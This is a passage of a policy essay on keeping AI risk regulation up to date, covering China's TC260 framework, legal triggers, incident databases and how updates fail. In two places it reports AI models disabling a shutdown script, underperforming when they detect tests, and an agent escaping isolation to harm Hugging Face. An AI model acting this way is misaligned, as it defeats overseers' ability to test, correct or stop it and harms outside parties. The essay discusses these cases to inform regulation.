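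TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides the risks of agents into four groups: stolen or excessive permissions, faulty plans, compromised tools and corrupted memory. A separate category covers AI in robots and vehicles. The preface says that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction go beyond what humans can predict and control.

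The new version also includes recent cases. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and others that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It adds that models have broken out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. This last case closely resembles the Hugging Face intrusion, which became public only two months earlier.

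The speed is impressive, but a document that nobody has to obey is much easier to revise. The law firm Haynes Boone's note *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* called the first version non-binding, and the third isn't mandatory either. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that regulators may still use it as a benchmark. A company that ignores the framework might therefore have trouble with officials later, even though it hasn't broken a rule.

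The guidance can also lead to more formal rules. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and China has since put standards on labelling AI content into effect. Sheehan and Singer report that, ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. The advantage of this two-step process is that officials can add a speculative risk to the guidance early and wait for better evidence before they make anyone spend money on it.

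But the two steps can also produce very different priorities. Sheehan and Singer count nearly 30 risks in version 2.0 and point out that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content. A risk could stay in the guidance for years without any enforceable duty to address it. The list is also political. Version 3.0 includes foreign export controls that cut off chips and software among the risks within AI systems, although they are more a trade dispute than a fault in the technology.

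An official quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) says China wants its AI Safety Governance Framework to develop in step with the technology. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the updates also help the Cyberspace Administration keep its influence over AI policy, which may be another reason for the yearly schedule. If so, the agency might publish a new version every September even when the risks haven't changed enough to need one.

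### Triggers set in advance

Delegated powers, scheduled reviews and guidance all require officials to notice a change and then decide what to do. With a trigger, legislators decide beforehand what to measure, what result activates the trigger, and what duty then applies. Bengio and colleagues proposed this approach for rules that would tighten as AI reached certain capabilities.

Companies already use triggers in their own safety frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Acting before there was proof is a good precedent for a law. But a company can rewrite its own thresholds when they become inconvenient, which would be much harder if they were in a statute.

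A trigger's effect should depend on how reliable the measurement is. Suppose developers test 100 models a year, and five of them could help someone make a biological weapon. The test catches four of the five but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 95, which is nine or ten models. Only about 30% of the flagged models are dangerous. These false alarms are tolerable if a flag leads to an independent examination and tighter security for a month. But if a flag leads to a permanent ban, regulators would ban more than two harmless models for each dangerous one.

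Missed models are a bigger problem, particularly if models can recognise a test and hide their capabilities, as TC260 describes. If the test then caught only two in five dangerous models, three a year would avoid the duty, and their developers could truthfully say that the models had passed. A law should not rely on a single test. It could also use signs of dangerous capabilities from a model's ordinary work inside the company, where the model is less likely to treat a task as a test.

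Incidents can also serve as triggers. A law could say that if an agent gets out of its test environment, the developer must stop similar tests until an outside inspector has checked the isolation. OpenAI would have triggered this rule in July 2026 even if its agents had not gone on to harm Hugging Face. For present harms, the trigger might be statistical. If a hiring tool rejected women much more often than similarly qualified men at three employers, the law could require an audit at every employer that used it.

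Triggers work only if developers have prepared for them. The World Internet Conference recommends that developers keep the ability to hand control to a person, reduce a system's functions, return to an earlier version or shut the system down. A legal duty to withdraw a dangerous version within an hour won't work unless the developer has kept an earlier version ready to replace it.

The main weakness of triggers is that legislators can write them only for dangers they have already imagined. A law written in 2021 might have included a trigger for biased credit scores, but probably not one for 1,200 AI agents cooperating on a cyberattack. Adding new triggers still requires reviews and delegated powers.

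### Where does the evidence come from?

Officials need evidence of present and possible future harms to decide whether to add a category. Incident databases provide the most direct evidence of present harms. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely heavily on public reports, so they contain many deepfakes and chatbot scandals but few rejections by hiring software, which often go unnoticed. The databases are most useful for identifying new kinds of incidents, for which even two or three well-documented cases may be enough.

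For risks that haven't caused incidents, officials can consult the AI Risk Repository, a database from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Slattery and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 paper, *The AI Risk Repository*, with 777 risks collected from 43 existing lists. They sorted the risks by whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional and whether it happened before or after deployment. They also sorted them into seven subject areas, such as discrimination, misinformation and failures of AI systems. By 2025 the repository had more than 1,600 entries and a new subdivision for risks from interactions between AI agents.

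The growth is mostly due to more people publishing lists, and many of their entries overlap. It doesn't mean that AI became twice as dangerous in a year. The number of entries on a subject is also a poor guide to how serious it is.

The repository is probably most useful for finding gaps. *ASTRA* and Anthropic's first safety framework both left out economy-wide job losses and the long-term decline of human thinking skills. Officials who compared the two lists with the repository would have found entries on declining employment and on people losing their independence to AI. They would then have had to decide whether to include these risks.

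About two-thirds of the original 777 risks arose after deployment and only a tenth before it. That may partly explain why many laws cover products on the market but not models that companies use internally. A list compiled from older lists will tend to have the same gaps.

The United Nations has set up another source of evidence, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. The panel summarises research for governments without recommending policies. It produced its first report in July 2026, for a meeting of governments in Geneva. The Hugging Face intrusion took place in the same month, and the panel reviewed it in a short thematic brief on 21 September. If the panel could publish only once a year, governments might have waited until the middle of 2027 for its view.

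Such briefs could be a good basis for a delegated act or a scheduled review, because they are public and don't come from a company or a single government. But the panel has no power to inspect developers, so it depends on what others disclose. If a national regulator had the power to demand OpenAI's records and used it, it would know more than the panel within a few days.

### How updates go wrong

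Delay is the most obvious failure, and its consequences depend on the risk. If a regulator takes two years to add a harmful kind of school software to its list, many children suffer in the meantime, but the regulator can still correct the software. If it takes two years to cover a model that can help design a virus, it could be too late to prevent misuse. Legislators could therefore allow temporary measures for severe risks, such as an emergency designation that expires after six months unless officials confirm it with better evidence.

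Lobbying can distort an update as well as delay it. Every review gives companies another chance to weaken a definition, and they can usually afford to attend more meetings than the people their products affect. Technical guidance has the same problem, and Alibaba and Huawei were among the organisations acknowledged in version 2.0 of China's guidance. Excluding developers altogether would be a mistake, since they often understand their models best, but an agency can publish their submissions and explain which ones it accepted.

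Categories also tend to accumulate. Officials can say they have responded to public concern when they add a risk, but they will get the blame if they remove one and it later causes harm. Suppose a law requires each developer to assess 30 risks for every major release, and each assessment takes one person a week. A company with ten releases a year needs 300 person-weeks, or about six full-time staff. If the list grows to 60 risks without anyone removing outdated entries, the company needs about twelve staff, or the same six have to spend half as long on each risk.

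According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.6-7*, a compliance guide, the Commission can remove a use from the EU's high-risk list if that use no longer poses a significant risk. This test is reasonable, but someone has to raise the matter first. An expiry date would require the regulator to review each category. A category might lapse after three years, for example, unless the regulator renewed it and published its reasons.

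Expiry dates suit present harms better than catastrophic risks. If bias in some type of software has become rare, this may be because the rules work, and officials can find out by letting a duty lapse and watching whether the bias returns. They can't safely run the same experiment on a rule about engineered viruses, and the absence of a disaster is very weak evidence that the rule was unnecessary. A category of catastrophic risk should therefore stay on the list until officials publish a good reason to remove it, although they should still review the particular duties under it.

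Frequent changes also create legal uncertainty. A developer might start a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, believing it is safely below the EU's threshold, and learn halfway through that the Commission has lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^24. This would be especially hard for small companies, which can't keep a legal team ready for every possible change. A public register could help them. In 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group backed by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory proposed a registry of AI uses that experts had already evaluated and classified. Axios' *A new way to classify powerful AI* reports that both organizations thought the categories in the EU's draft were too rigid and wanted something officials could update more easily than legislation. They also wanted officials to record each use's benefits, which a list of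 harms leaves out.

A registry would work well for hiring tools and other familiar products, because a company could look up how officials had treated something similar. It would be less useful to the developer of a new frontier model with abilities that nobody has evaluated. The simplest way to protect that developer is to give advance notice, so that a lower threshold applies only to training runs that begin at least six months after it is announced. The law would need an exception for models that tests had already shown to be dangerous, since developers could otherwise release them during the notice period.
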